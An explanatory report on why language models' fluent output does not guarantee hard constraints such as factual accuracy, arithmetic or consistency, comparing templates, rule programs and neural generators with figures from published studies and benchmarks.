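# Fluency and Correctness in Language Model Text under Hard Constraints

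## What is a hard constraint on generated text, and why does fluency not satisfy it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text and writes new text on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and organisations use these models to draft financial summaries, product descriptions, letters and computer code. The prose is nearly always grammatical and easy to read, but many of these jobs require more than that. A summary of a company's accounts has to give the figures in the accounts, its totals have to add up, and its second page must not contradict its first.

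A hard constraint is a requirement that every released text must meet. A soft constraint only makes compliance more likely. The instruction "use only the figures in the table" is soft because a model usually follows it but occasionally does not. Engineers who need a hard constraint have to build it around the model, because the way a language model produces text does not guarantee compliance. They can write a template with fixed wording and let rules fill in the blanks, block forbidden words while the model is writing, or check each finished draft and send back any that fail.

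### Writing one token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model scores the longer text in the same way, and the process repeats until the software draws a special end marker.

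The probability of a whole text w₁, w₂, …, wₙ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, where the bar means "given":

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This holds exactly for any probability distribution over texts, as *Large Language Models* (2026) derives by applying the definition of conditional probability over and over. The numbers that go into it come from training, which adjusts the model so that the product comes out as large as possible for the texts in the training collection. In practice the training program minimises this quantity, summed over every token in the collection:

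loss = − Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The training objective is a sum that depends only on each token, the tokens before it and the probability that the model gave it. A false sentence in the training text affects the model in the same way as a true one because, in Aboulalaâ's words, "no term in its objective refers to the world". A high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct.

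Typical text is often true, because people mostly write what they believe and are often right. This is why language models get as many facts right as they do. But typical text can also be false. Suppose a text has reached "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in", and the model gives probability 0.7 to 1932, the correct year, and 0.2 to 1923, the year construction began (treating each year as a single token). Then one text in five will give the year as 1923, in a sentence as grammatical as the correct one.

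Always taking the most probable token would work here, but it fails wherever the most probable continuation is false. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how uneven training data can cause this, particularly when the correct fact is rare or when different texts express it in different ways. Nucleus sampling, the usual remedy for odd word choices, does not help either. It keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95, and draws from those. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. Removing them protects fluency, but with a threshold of 0.9, both 1932 and 1923 can still be drawn.

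A natural thought is that cleaner training data would solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that it would not. They assume a training collection with no errors in it at all, and they compare two tasks. One is generating text. The other is sorting texts into correct and erroneous, on a test set of which half comes from the training distribution and half consists of errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting: let it accept a text whenever it gives that text a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The two error rates then obey an inequality:

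generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (correct texts ÷ erroneous texts) − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution each give to the accepted texts. The paper argues that δ is small after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The fraction is also small in cases like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot sort right dates from wrong ones when it has never seen the birthday. The sorting error is therefore large, which makes the generation error large too. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

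A program can avoid all errors without contradicting the theorem by answering "I don't know" to everything. Such a program is a very bad model of language, but later training can move a real model some way in that direction. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, so the result holds whatever order the model writes words in, not only when it writes one token at a time.

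### Passing a check and being right

Fluency, validity and correctness are easy to confuse. Fluency is how grammatical, natural and readable a text is, regardless of what it says. Validity is whether the text passes a particular check that someone has written down. Correctness is whether the text is true or does what was wanted, which a check may capture only in part.

Kalai and colleagues give an example of output that satisfies a hard constraint but is false. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday in the form DD-MM, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three would pass a check on the date format, but they are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They are hallucinations, meaning content that is false or that the given source does not support.

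A constraint is hard when the chance that a released text violates it is zero. If a model obeys an instruction in 99.9% of texts and a company releases 10,000 of them, the company should expect about ten violations, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. The unaided model cannot reduce the chance of a violation to zero, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, including tokens that would break the rule. Something outside the model has to remove those tokens or catch the violation after the text is generated.

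Because hard constraints apply only to released text, a system that publishes nothing satisfies all of them. So does a system that always publishes the same harmless sentence. A guarantee of validity is therefore useful only with some account of how often the system produces a text, how good that text is and how long it takes.

### Facts, sums and contradictions

People mostly place three kinds of requirements on generated text. Factual requirements concern agreement with the world or a given source, mathematical requirements concern calculation and proof, and consistency requirements concern agreement between parts of the text. The following invented advertisement for a guided walk reads well but breaks all three.

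> The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to traffic in **1923** (factual error) and still carries trains, cars and pedestrians between the city and the north shore. The guided walk across it runs every day except Monday. Tickets cost $40 for adults and $25 for children, so a family of two adults and three children pays **$145** (mathematical error). Visitors who prefer a quieter bridge should book the **Monday morning** walk (consistency error).

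The bridge opened in 1932. The family pays 2 × 40 + 3 × 25 = 155 dollars. Either sentence about Monday could be true on its own, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to object. A strong model today would rarely get the family's total wrong, but rarely being wrong satisfies only a soft constraint.

Each error needs a different kind of evidence to expose it, and what a check can guarantee depends on what it has to consult.

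| What the check consults | Kind of requirement | What it can settle | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grammar (formal rules for the shape of a text) | Form only | The year has four digits; the price is a number | 1923 has four digits too |
| A database | Factual | The year matches the stored record | The record itself |
| A calculator | Mathematical | The total follows from the prices | The prices, or the choice of sum |
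| A proof checker (a program that tests each step of a formal proof) | Mathematical | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what the prose means |
| The rest of the text | Consistency | The two statements about Monday conflict | Two statements can agree and both be false |
| The world | Factual | When the bridge really opened | Whatever the observer misread or failed to look at |

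The last row is difficult to check automatically. A program can't directly observe the opening of a bridge in 1932. It can only compare the text with documents that someone has decided to trust, so it can guarantee only that the text agrees with those documents. Arithmetic is easier to check, because a calculator can settle the sum once the prices and the formula are fixed.

### Readers as the last check

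Many organisations leave the checking to whoever reads the text, and most of the evidence suggests that this works poorly.

In 2026 communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested whether fluent language makes up for false content. *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, on the university's research news page, reports that users rated an eloquent system that shared incorrect information just as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. Because the two systems differed in both manner and accuracy, users may have noticed some of the errors, but the equal ratings show that good prose can offset any penalty for them.

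Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asking 81 participants to rate fluent summaries, some true and some fabricated. With no other signal to go on, participants gave the fabrications a mean of 6.28 and the true texts 5.78, a difference well within chance (p = .43). The paper connects this to an older finding in psychology, that people treat how easily they take in a statement as a sign of its truth. That habit had some basis when polished writing required education and effort, but polish now takes almost no effort, so it is only weak evidence of the care behind a text.

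Zhang and colleagues then added a display showing how much of each text had evidence behind it, and the true texts came out 4.15 points ahead. But the researchers had set the display by hand so that it was always right. Readers can use an accurate check, but building one is harder. When the researchers audited the automatic score meant to drive the display on 200 generated answers, it separated hallucinations from sound answers barely better than chance (0.535, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

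Length can have a similar effect. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) found that people were more confident in longer explanations even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Asking people to judge carefully does not reliably prevent such errors. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) gave evaluators explicit criteria over three rounds of testing, but the evaluators still often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and grounding in sources. They relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser.

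The best evidence that readers can detect false text is in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of how people perceive AI-generated disinformation. Its participants judged truthfulness correctly for 75.1% of the fake AI-written items and 65.8% of the legitimate ones. These rates are well above chance, but a reader with them would be a poor filter. Given 100 texts, 10 of them false, such a reader would on average accept two or three of the false ones and reject about 31 of the 90 true ones. People who read their own field's documents for a living may well do better, but no plausible improvement would reduce the number of missed errors to zero, as a hard constraint requires.

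Readers may not check whether fluent text is correct. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more credible people found it. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before going on, some could click if they wished, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among those who clicked. When clicking was optional, slightly more than half did not.

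## What do templates guarantee that neural generators do not?

A template is fixed text with slots that a program fills from a data record. Mail-merge letters use templates, as do station announcements such as "[train] is leaving [town] now", where the brackets mark the slots. Because the slots are filled only from the record, the program cannot make up a figure. A neural generator, such as a language model, learns to write from examples instead of following written rules. Its designers can measure how often it makes something up, but they cannot guarantee that it never will.

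### From three records to two sentences

The first row below comes from GoalGetter, a program that generates Dutch football reports, which van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune (2005) describe in *Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation*. The other two rows are fictional, and the templates are much simpler than GoalGetter's.

| Event | Player | Team | Minute | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
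| Goal | Kluivert | Ajax | 38 | Penalty |
| Yellow card | Kluivert | Ajax | 52 | |
| Yellow card | Bakker | Ajax | 61 | |

The program starts by choosing content. The full match file may also list corners and substitutions, but the designer's rule keeps only goals and cards, which leaves these three records. The program then looks for templates that fit them and finds two:

> [player] scored [goal type] in the [minute] minute.
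>
> [players] [has/have] since received [a yellow card/yellow cards].

Each template carries a condition. The second applies only if every card came after the goal in the sentence before, because otherwise the word "since" would be false. Here both cards did, so the program fills the slots, turning "38" into "38th" and "penalty" into "a penalty" on the way:

> Kluivert scored a penalty in the 38th minute. Kluivert has since received a yellow card. Bakker has since received a yellow card.

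The last two sentences differ only in their subject, so the program joins them. Two players make a plural subject, and an agreement rule changes "has" to "have" and "a yellow card" to "yellow cards". A pronoun rule then replaces a player's name with "he" if the previous sentence was about the same player:

> Kluivert scored a penalty in the 38th minute. He and Bakker have since received yellow cards.

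Every name and number in the result comes from the table, and this will be true for every match. The template doesn't guarantee that the rest of the wording is correct. "Since" is correct only because the designer remembered to add a condition, and "he" only because the designer had a men's league in mind. The same program would get the pronouns wrong in a women's match. The result also omits the minutes of the two cards because the second template has no slot for them.

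A template text agrees with its data as long as the fixed wording is true whenever the condition for using it holds. The designer can check this before the program writes anything. A restaurant description with eight optional fields has at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations of present and missing fields, and one person can read an example of each in an afternoon. A neural generator has no equivalent list of cases, so someone has to check the texts it generates.

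Template designers sometimes miss cases. In *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text*, Mahlaza, Keet and colleagues (2021) built templates for short biographies. One template had "was a" before the slot for a profession, so it produced "was a Architect from Germany". Another text named Ajax Cape Town F.C. four times in a list of five clubs, because no rule removed repeats. The templates also took so long to write that they covered only 75% of the training data.

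### Templates and "real" generation

According to van Deemter and colleagues, the opposition between templates and "real" language generation is false. Researchers had long considered templates inferior to "real" generation, in which a program converts data into an abstract representation of meaning and then, over several stages, into words. They thought templates produced dull text, were hard to maintain and had no basis in linguistics.

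The paper's main example is GoalGetter, whose templates are syntax trees with gaps. To fill the player slot, the program generates every suitable expression, such as "Kluivert", "the striker" or "he", and builds a sentence with each. It discards the sentences that break the grammar of pronouns or do not fit the text so far, then picks one of the rest at random. The paper goes through the tasks that any generator has to do, from choosing content to referring to people and joining sentences, and finds that a template system could do all of them with the same linguistic rules as other generators. Agreement is the weakest point, since many template systems handle it with ad hoc fixes, but the YAG system works out that "John and Mary" is plural and so picks "walk" over "walks".

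The guarantee against invented facts seems to come from having people write rules that use only the data, rather than from templates as such. A full grammar can therefore provide it as well as a mail merge can. Richer rules make the guarantee harder to verify, however, because they can produce more sentences than anyone could read.

FORGe, a generator from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, uses both templates and grammars. As Mille and Dasiopoulou explain in *FORGe at E2E 2017*, it attaches to each type of fact a small template that represents its meaning, then applies grammars that combine these templates and turn them into sentences.

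### The neural turn

In the mid-2010s researchers began to train neural networks to turn data into text in a single step. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, gave several such networks the statistics of professional basketball games, about 628 records per game, and trained them to write summaries like those of sports journalists, which average 337 words. For comparison they wrote a crude template program that produced one sentence for the result, one for each of the six top scorers, and a standard ending. A separate program then extracted statements such as "Miami Heat, 95 points" from each summary and checked them against the game's statistics.

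| Result on the test games | Templates | Best neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that match the data | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Matching statements per summary | 49.6 | 12.8 |
| Share of the journalist's facts that the summary also gives | 64.7% | 27.2% |
| BLEU | 6.8 | 14.5 |

The neural model scored twice as high as the templates on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written one. The model had learned sportswriting phrases such as "19 percent from deep", but it also wrote that "the Rockets were able to out-rebound the Rockets".

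The 99.3% figure slightly overstates the templates' accuracy. Their standard ending always says that one team will next play the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other will play the Bulls away, whatever the real fixtures are. This sentence is false after almost every game, even though none of its slots contains an error. The checking program ignores it because the program looks only for the kinds of statistic in the table.

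In the 2017 E2E NLG Challenge, 17 institutions submitted 62 systems that described restaurants from up to eight fields, such as name, price range and area. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018) reports crowd workers' ratings of 20 of the entries and a baseline. The raters saw only the text when judging naturalness, but also saw the data when judging overall quality. A plain neural network came first for naturalness but was in the bottom group for quality. Hand-written templates from the Technical University of Darmstadt came second for quality, behind a neural system that ranked its candidate sentences by how well they covered the data. The Darmstadt templates were middling for naturalness, and two systems that extracted templates automatically from the training texts came last. A longer analysis, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language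 Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019), concludes that neural models without a strong control on meaning often failed to express the input correctly.

Puzikov and Gurevych developed the Darmstadt templates in a few hours and also trained a neural model. They compare the two in *E2E NLG Challenge*. The neural model beat the organisers' baseline on all five automatic scores, but in 100 sampled outputs it dropped content 49 times, compared with 9 times for the baseline and none for the templates. The researchers marked the outputs themselves, so their finding that their own templates had no errors of any kind deserves some caution, though omissions are fairly easy to count.

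The training data probably taught the model to omit information. Crowd workers wrote the example descriptions and could skip fields they thought unimportant, so about 40% of the examples add or leave out information. Automatic scores that compare the model's output with similar examples will not penalise it for skipping fields.

The other contest, which Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017) describe in *The WebNLG Challenge*, used facts written as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Chopin, birthplace, Poland). In *Neural data-to-text generation*, Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019) used the contest's data to test whether neural networks write better when they go through the traditional stages one at a time. Their pipeline puts the facts in order, divides them into sentences, chooses the words, chooses between names and pronouns, and finally inflects the verbs.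 Their end-to-end version goes straight from triples to text. The table gives the results for one of the two network designs they tried, along with FORGe and the human-written texts. Raters scored each text from 1 to 7 on how clearly it expressed the data, and two of the researchers checked a smaller sample for missing and added facts.

| System | Score, topics in the training data | Score, new topics | Texts that gave every fact | Texts that added facts |
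|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 5.21 | 3.03 | 47% | 41% |
| Pipeline of networks | 5.48 | 4.67 | 67% | 1% |
| FORGe (rules) | 5.35 | 5.24 | 91% | 0% |
| Human writers | 5.80 | 5.63 | 99% | 12% |

Most of the errors occurred on the new topics. Given four facts about the Swedish songwriter Ace Wilder, one end-to-end network wrote about a test pilot who was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis. The pipeline produced "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter" and left out her birth year and musical background, the two kinds of fact that were not in its training data. Omitting a fact is usually safer than stating a false one, but it can be dangerous when the fact is a drug allergy.

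FORGe had an advantage here because its designers knew all the topics in advance and wrote rules to cover them, including the topics that were new to the networks. On the topics that the networks had seen, the pipeline scored slightly higher.

Ratings from the public would not have exposed all of these faults. When Mahlaza and colleagues had crowd workers rate 205 biographical texts, the neural texts with dropped or invented content did not score significantly lower than the other neural texts.

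### Rules that a language model writes

Language models write code well, which suggests a way to avoid most of the labour of writing rules by hand. A model can write the rules once, and an ordinary program can then use them to produce every text without calling the model.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) used a language model to write the rules. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, one WebNLG training example at a time and prompted it for a few lines of Python that would turn the triples into the human-written text. Their software ran each rule and accepted it if the output came within five single-character edits of that text. Otherwise, the software reported what had gone wrong and the model tried again. This produced 3,408 rules in just under seven hours. The model then generated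 further examples with new combinations of predicates and wrote about 110,000 more rules from those.

The finished program looks for a rule that matches the input's predicates exactly. If there is none, it splits the input into the largest pieces for which it has rules. If no rule fits a triple, it prints the subject, predicate and object in a row, as in "Chopin birthplace Poland".

In a sample of 75 inputs, human judges found major hallucinations (facts that the data did not support) in 13% of the program's texts. The figure was 7% when Llama 3 wrote the texts directly, and 33% for BART, an older and much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the same examples. The program contained no neural network, yet it did no better than Llama 3, which had written it, and perhaps did worse. The researchers suspect that the hallucinations came from errors in the rules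 and in the made-up examples behind some of those rules. A false statement in a rule's fixed wording recurs every time the program uses the rule, but a programmer can remove it permanently. One programmer who repaired five such outputs took an average of three minutes on each.

In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) replaced these many small rules with one program per topic and used no human-written texts. Five agents, most of them language models with separate instructions, divide the work as a software team might.

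The Test Engineer makes up examples, each a set of triples with a suitable text, until at least three cover each predicate in the database. The Software Architect designs the program as a list of functions, and the Software Engineer writes them one by one. The Evaluator runs the program on the examples and asks a language model whether each output is correct, meaning that the text gives every fact, adds none and reads well. It stops after five failures to save time. The Code Analyst then studies the failures and either gives the Software Engineer a list of functions to rewrite or asks the Software Architect for a new design. The loop ends when the program passes every test or reaches the limit of 10 rounds for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or 25 for the open models. Lango and Dušek ran the process three times and kept the program that passed the most tests. They ended up with 16 programs for WebNLG, typically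 168 lines long.

Six experts then judged the texts that three systems wrote for the same 100 inputs. The last row gives the time each system needed for the full test set.

| | Fine-tuned BART | Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | Rules by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Minor hallucinations, such as a misspelt name | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Omissions | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Clumsy or ungrammatical wording | 20% | 22% | 19% |
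| Repetitions | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Running time | 249 s (GPU) | 6,360 s (GPU) | 7 s (one CPU) |

Neural models normally run on a GPU, a specialised and expensive chip, while a CPU is the ordinary processor in any computer. BART took 1,910 seconds on the CPU. The earlier paper by Warczyński and colleagues gives identical times for BART and for the previous version of Llama, so the ratio of about 900 between Llama and the rules is only approximate, though an error large enough to change the ranking seems very unlikely.

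Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. And if the rules and Llama were equally prone to major hallucinations, a split as lopsided as five to none would still occur one time in 16. Lango and Dušek warn that their programs may produce false statements and need thorough testing before use. They can be less sure of the output than a designer who has read all 256 cases, because a language model wrote the rules and the tests, and another marked the results. But the programs are short enough to inspect. Two software engineers took 9.6 seconds on average to find the line of code that produced a given word. They also repaired every omission that the judges had found, nearly always in under five minutes.

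The rules lose ground in fluency when the inputs change. Lango and Dušek had Llama 3.3 judge the outputs on a wider range of data:

| Test data | Grammatical: Llama | Grammatical: rules | Added facts: Llama | Added facts: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG test set | 75% | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| Further true facts | 98% | 73% | 3% | 3% |
| Facts about fictional entities | 94% | 74% | 2% | 4% |
| True facts with the names swapped | 82% | 52% | 21% | 7% |

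Llama scored its own output here, which may have raised its scores. In the human evaluation, the rules had slightly fewer wording problems than Llama. But gaps of 20 to 30 points are too large to dismiss. They arose partly because some programs crashed on the three newer test sets, where the dates were in a different format. The last row also shows a weakness of the prompted model. When the names no longer matched the facts it had presumably learned in training, it added unsupported material to a fifth of its texts. A rule cannot do this because it has no learned facts to draw on.

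### Newer models

BART dates from 2019 and Llama 3.3 from December 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model would do. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, tested newer models on WebNLG and similar data, including GPT-5 mini and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, with reasoning off or at its minimum. They did not include a rule-based system. One researcher checked texts for 110 inputs by hand, and another reviewed the failures and the disputed cases.

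Nemotron omitted a fact in one of the 110 texts and never contradicted the data or garbled a name. T5-large, an older model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, omitted facts in 11 texts and contradicted the data or garbled names in 10. But Nemotron more often added plausible details that the data did not support, in 9 texts compared with 3 for T5-large. Nemotron's rate, about 8%, is no better than the 5% of major hallucinations for Llama 3.3, though the two teams may well have used different criteria. Some additions in the wider test were as slight as writing "official language" where the data had "language".

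Such additions are also hard to catch automatically. Two language models acting as judges found all or most of the contradictions and garbled names, but only one of the 12 texts with added details. Newer models seem to have largely solved omissions, where Lango and Dušek's rules did less well. But the models still embellish, which a template with carefully chosen wording avoids.

### Where templates are enough

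Templates are enough when the same few kinds of record recur, the possible values are known in advance, and readers care more about the facts than the style, as with departure announcements, account statements and restaurant listings. Puzikov and Gurevych concede that their templates offer little variety, but someone looking for a cheap Italian restaurant by the river is unlikely to mind. For such jobs, using a language model at run time gives nicer prose but adds expense and a small chance of error.

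Coverage fails when the inputs vary, because every new predicate needs wording and some combinations of predicates need their own. Warczyński and colleagues ended up with more than 113,000 rules and still had none for a predicate outside their training data. The later programs need far less code, but they too are built for particular predicates and formats. A cautious designer makes the program reject anything else, which preserves the guarantee but leaves some readers without a text. Rejecting every input that the templates of Mahlaza and colleagues do not fully cover would exclude about a quarter of the biographies.

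Templates also fail when the data do not contain what the reader wants to know. A template can report that profits fell by 8%, but it cannot explain why if the data do not include the reason. To explain the fall, a company needs a person or a language model to read other documents, and then needs another way to ensure that evidence supports the explanation.

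## Why do prompting and training not make a neural generator obey every time?

When no template fits the job, the easiest way to make a language model meet a requirement is to ask. A user can write "answer in exactly 100 words" in the prompt, which is the text that the model continues. A developer can fine-tune the model on answers that follow such requests, or steer it by changing values inside the network as it writes. These methods usually work, and they work better every year, but they are all soft, meaning that they make the model more likely to comply without guaranteeing that it will.

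Prompting and training can lower a token's score, but the softmax never turns a score into a probability of zero. Suppose a forbidden word has a probability of 0.2, and an instruction lowers its score by 5. The probability falls to about 0.0017, but the word can still appear. Nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens, would probably remove the word here, but only because the instruction had already lowered its probability. If an unusual prompt leaves the word at 0.2, nucleus sampling keeps it, and no one can test every prompt in advance.

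### Control before instructions

Until the early 2020s, most language models followed written instructions poorly, so researchers controlled them in other ways. Salesforce's 2019 CTRL model, for example, used control codes, which are labels such as "horror" or "reviews" placed at the start of each training text. The model learns which words tend to follow each label, and the user picks a label. The prose can be worse when few training texts had that label.

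Classifier-guided generation leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier, a small program that recognises an attribute such as positive tone. The best-known version, the Plug and Play Language Model (2019), shifts the network's internal values at each step to raise the classifier's score. A larger shift makes the tone more likely, but it also moves the output further from the text the model would otherwise have rated most probable, and the model's fluency comes from favouring that text.

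Leng, Portet and colleagues, in *Controllable Neural Natural Language Generation* (2020), measured this trade-off for structure and length, using the WebNLG facts. To control structure, they rearranged the facts in the training data to match the order and sentence breaks of the human-written texts, so that the network learned to treat its input as a plan. It then wrote the planned number of sentences 99% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, but BLEU fell from 57 to 51. Some of that fall may reflect the arrangement of facts rather than lost fluency, because the ordinary network was free to arrange them as the human writers tended to, which raises BLEU. No people rated the texts.

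Putting the target number of words at the front of the input, much like a control code, reduced the typical miss in length from about five words to three, but BLEU fell by two points. Leaving the input alone and keeping the end marker among the candidate tokens once the text had reached its target length barely reduced the misses, and it produced the sentence "Eberhard van der Laan is the name of the leader ,".

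### How a model comes to break a rule

The sentence about van der Laan went wrong in its opening words. "Is the name of the leader" is longer than "is the leader", and it left no good way to finish within the limit. A model writing in a single pass cannot go back, so its early words can make a later requirement impossible to meet. Suppose it has to divide $100 among four items and give the last one at least $20. If it writes 40, 30 and 15 for the first three, only $15 remains, so every continuation breaks a rule, although none of the three numbers breaks one by itself. Similarly, a text of exactly 100 words that must close with a set 12-word sentence has to end its previous sentence at word 88.

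*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment that fits this account. When models had to follow format rules while working on a second task, compliance with rules about the end of the answer fell most, by up to 50%. Compliance with prohibitions, which a model can obey one token at a time without planning, hardly fell.

Tokens cause a different kind of error. A model receives the word "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so the letters inside them are not directly visible to it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. Counting words is difficult for a similar reason, because a word may be one token or several and a model has to track the two counts separately as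 it writes.

Requirements can also compete with each other or with the task itself. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Most models write a usable recipe but repeat words, while models trained heavily on constraints tend to avoid repeats but write a worse recipe. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found a more ordinary case in computer code. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under a maximum length 99% and 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 20% and 2% of the time when five more style rules were added. Part of the drop may come from an added rule that required a licence notice, since pasting in a long legal paragraph breaks the line limit.

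A model sometimes breaks a rule because it has lost track of it. Kutomanov describes a test where users added formatting rules over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the rules at the end raised compliance by 22 points on average, so the difficulty was largely in retrieving rules from earlier turns.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a text has to meet k requirements and meets them with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ. If the failures are independent, meaning that breaking one requirement makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, then

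P(all k met) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If a model meets each of ten requirements 99% of the time, 90% of its texts comply fully. If it meets each one 95% of the time, only 60% do. To comply fully in 99% of texts, it would need to meet each requirement about 99.9% of the time.

Failures are often not independent, because a difficult prompt tends to cause several at once. When failures cluster, more texts meet every requirement than the formula predicts. But the formula can't be very wrong when the individual success rates are high. If each of ten requirements is met 99% of the time, the chance of meeting all ten is between 90% (if no two failures ever occur in the same text) and 99% (if they always occur together).

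In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of 14 models, every model met all its constraints together more often than it would if failures were independent. The average difference was 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports a much larger relative gap. With eight constraints, models met about 41% of them individually and all eight in 5.7% of answers. If failures were independent, the joint rate would be 0.41⁸, or 0.08%. Some of this gap probably comes from averaging easy and hard cases together, which would raise the joint rate even if failures were independent within each case.

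Harada and colleagues used the formula to make predictions from two sets of success rates. When they multiplied the rates for instructions given alone, their forecast for ten instructions was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they used rates measured with the other nine instructions present, it was off by 2 points. So multiplying was reasonable, at least for those instructions, and most of the error came from using rates that didn't reflect how much harder each instruction is to follow alongside others.

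### What current models score

The best evidence on how often models obey comes from benchmarks whose constraints a program can check, because language models are lenient judges. In one comparison by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o as the judge passed 66% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that tested each instruction passed 21%.

The standard instruction-following benchmark, IFEval, dates from 2023 and has 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words. By 2025 even some small models scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types, so they built IFBench, with 58 new ones. Its 300 prompts combine real user requests with one or two constraints, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, which supports the suspicion. Scores have risen quickly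 since then. xAI's Grok 4.3 leads the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, just ahead of an earlier Grok and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%, but it still fails about one prompt in six.

Training a model on constraints helps it follow them but can lower the general quality of its answers. Pyatkin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model write many answers, used programs to check and score them, and trained the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Its score rose from 81 to 92 on IFEval and from 26 to 45 on IFBench, but fell from 34 to 21 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality. The researchers suggest adding a reward for answers that people would prefer. They also found that models trained on one range of values did worse on another. For instance, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then face limits below 20. This suggests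 that training teaches habits that depend on the examples rather than a general rule.

IFBench uses at most two constraints at a time, but the instructions for a commercial chatbot can contain dozens. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rule, out of 160 attempts each.

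| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

Compounding alone would produce a much slower decline. If rule violations were independent, Sonnet 5's 94% rate of flawless essays with ten rules would mean that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays would have been flawless with 40 rules and 60% with 80. Performance also collapsed by 80 rules when Eliav counted only the five fixed rules, so the extra rules made models break ones they had previously kept. Rewriting the rules as a list, a table or prose did not prevent this.

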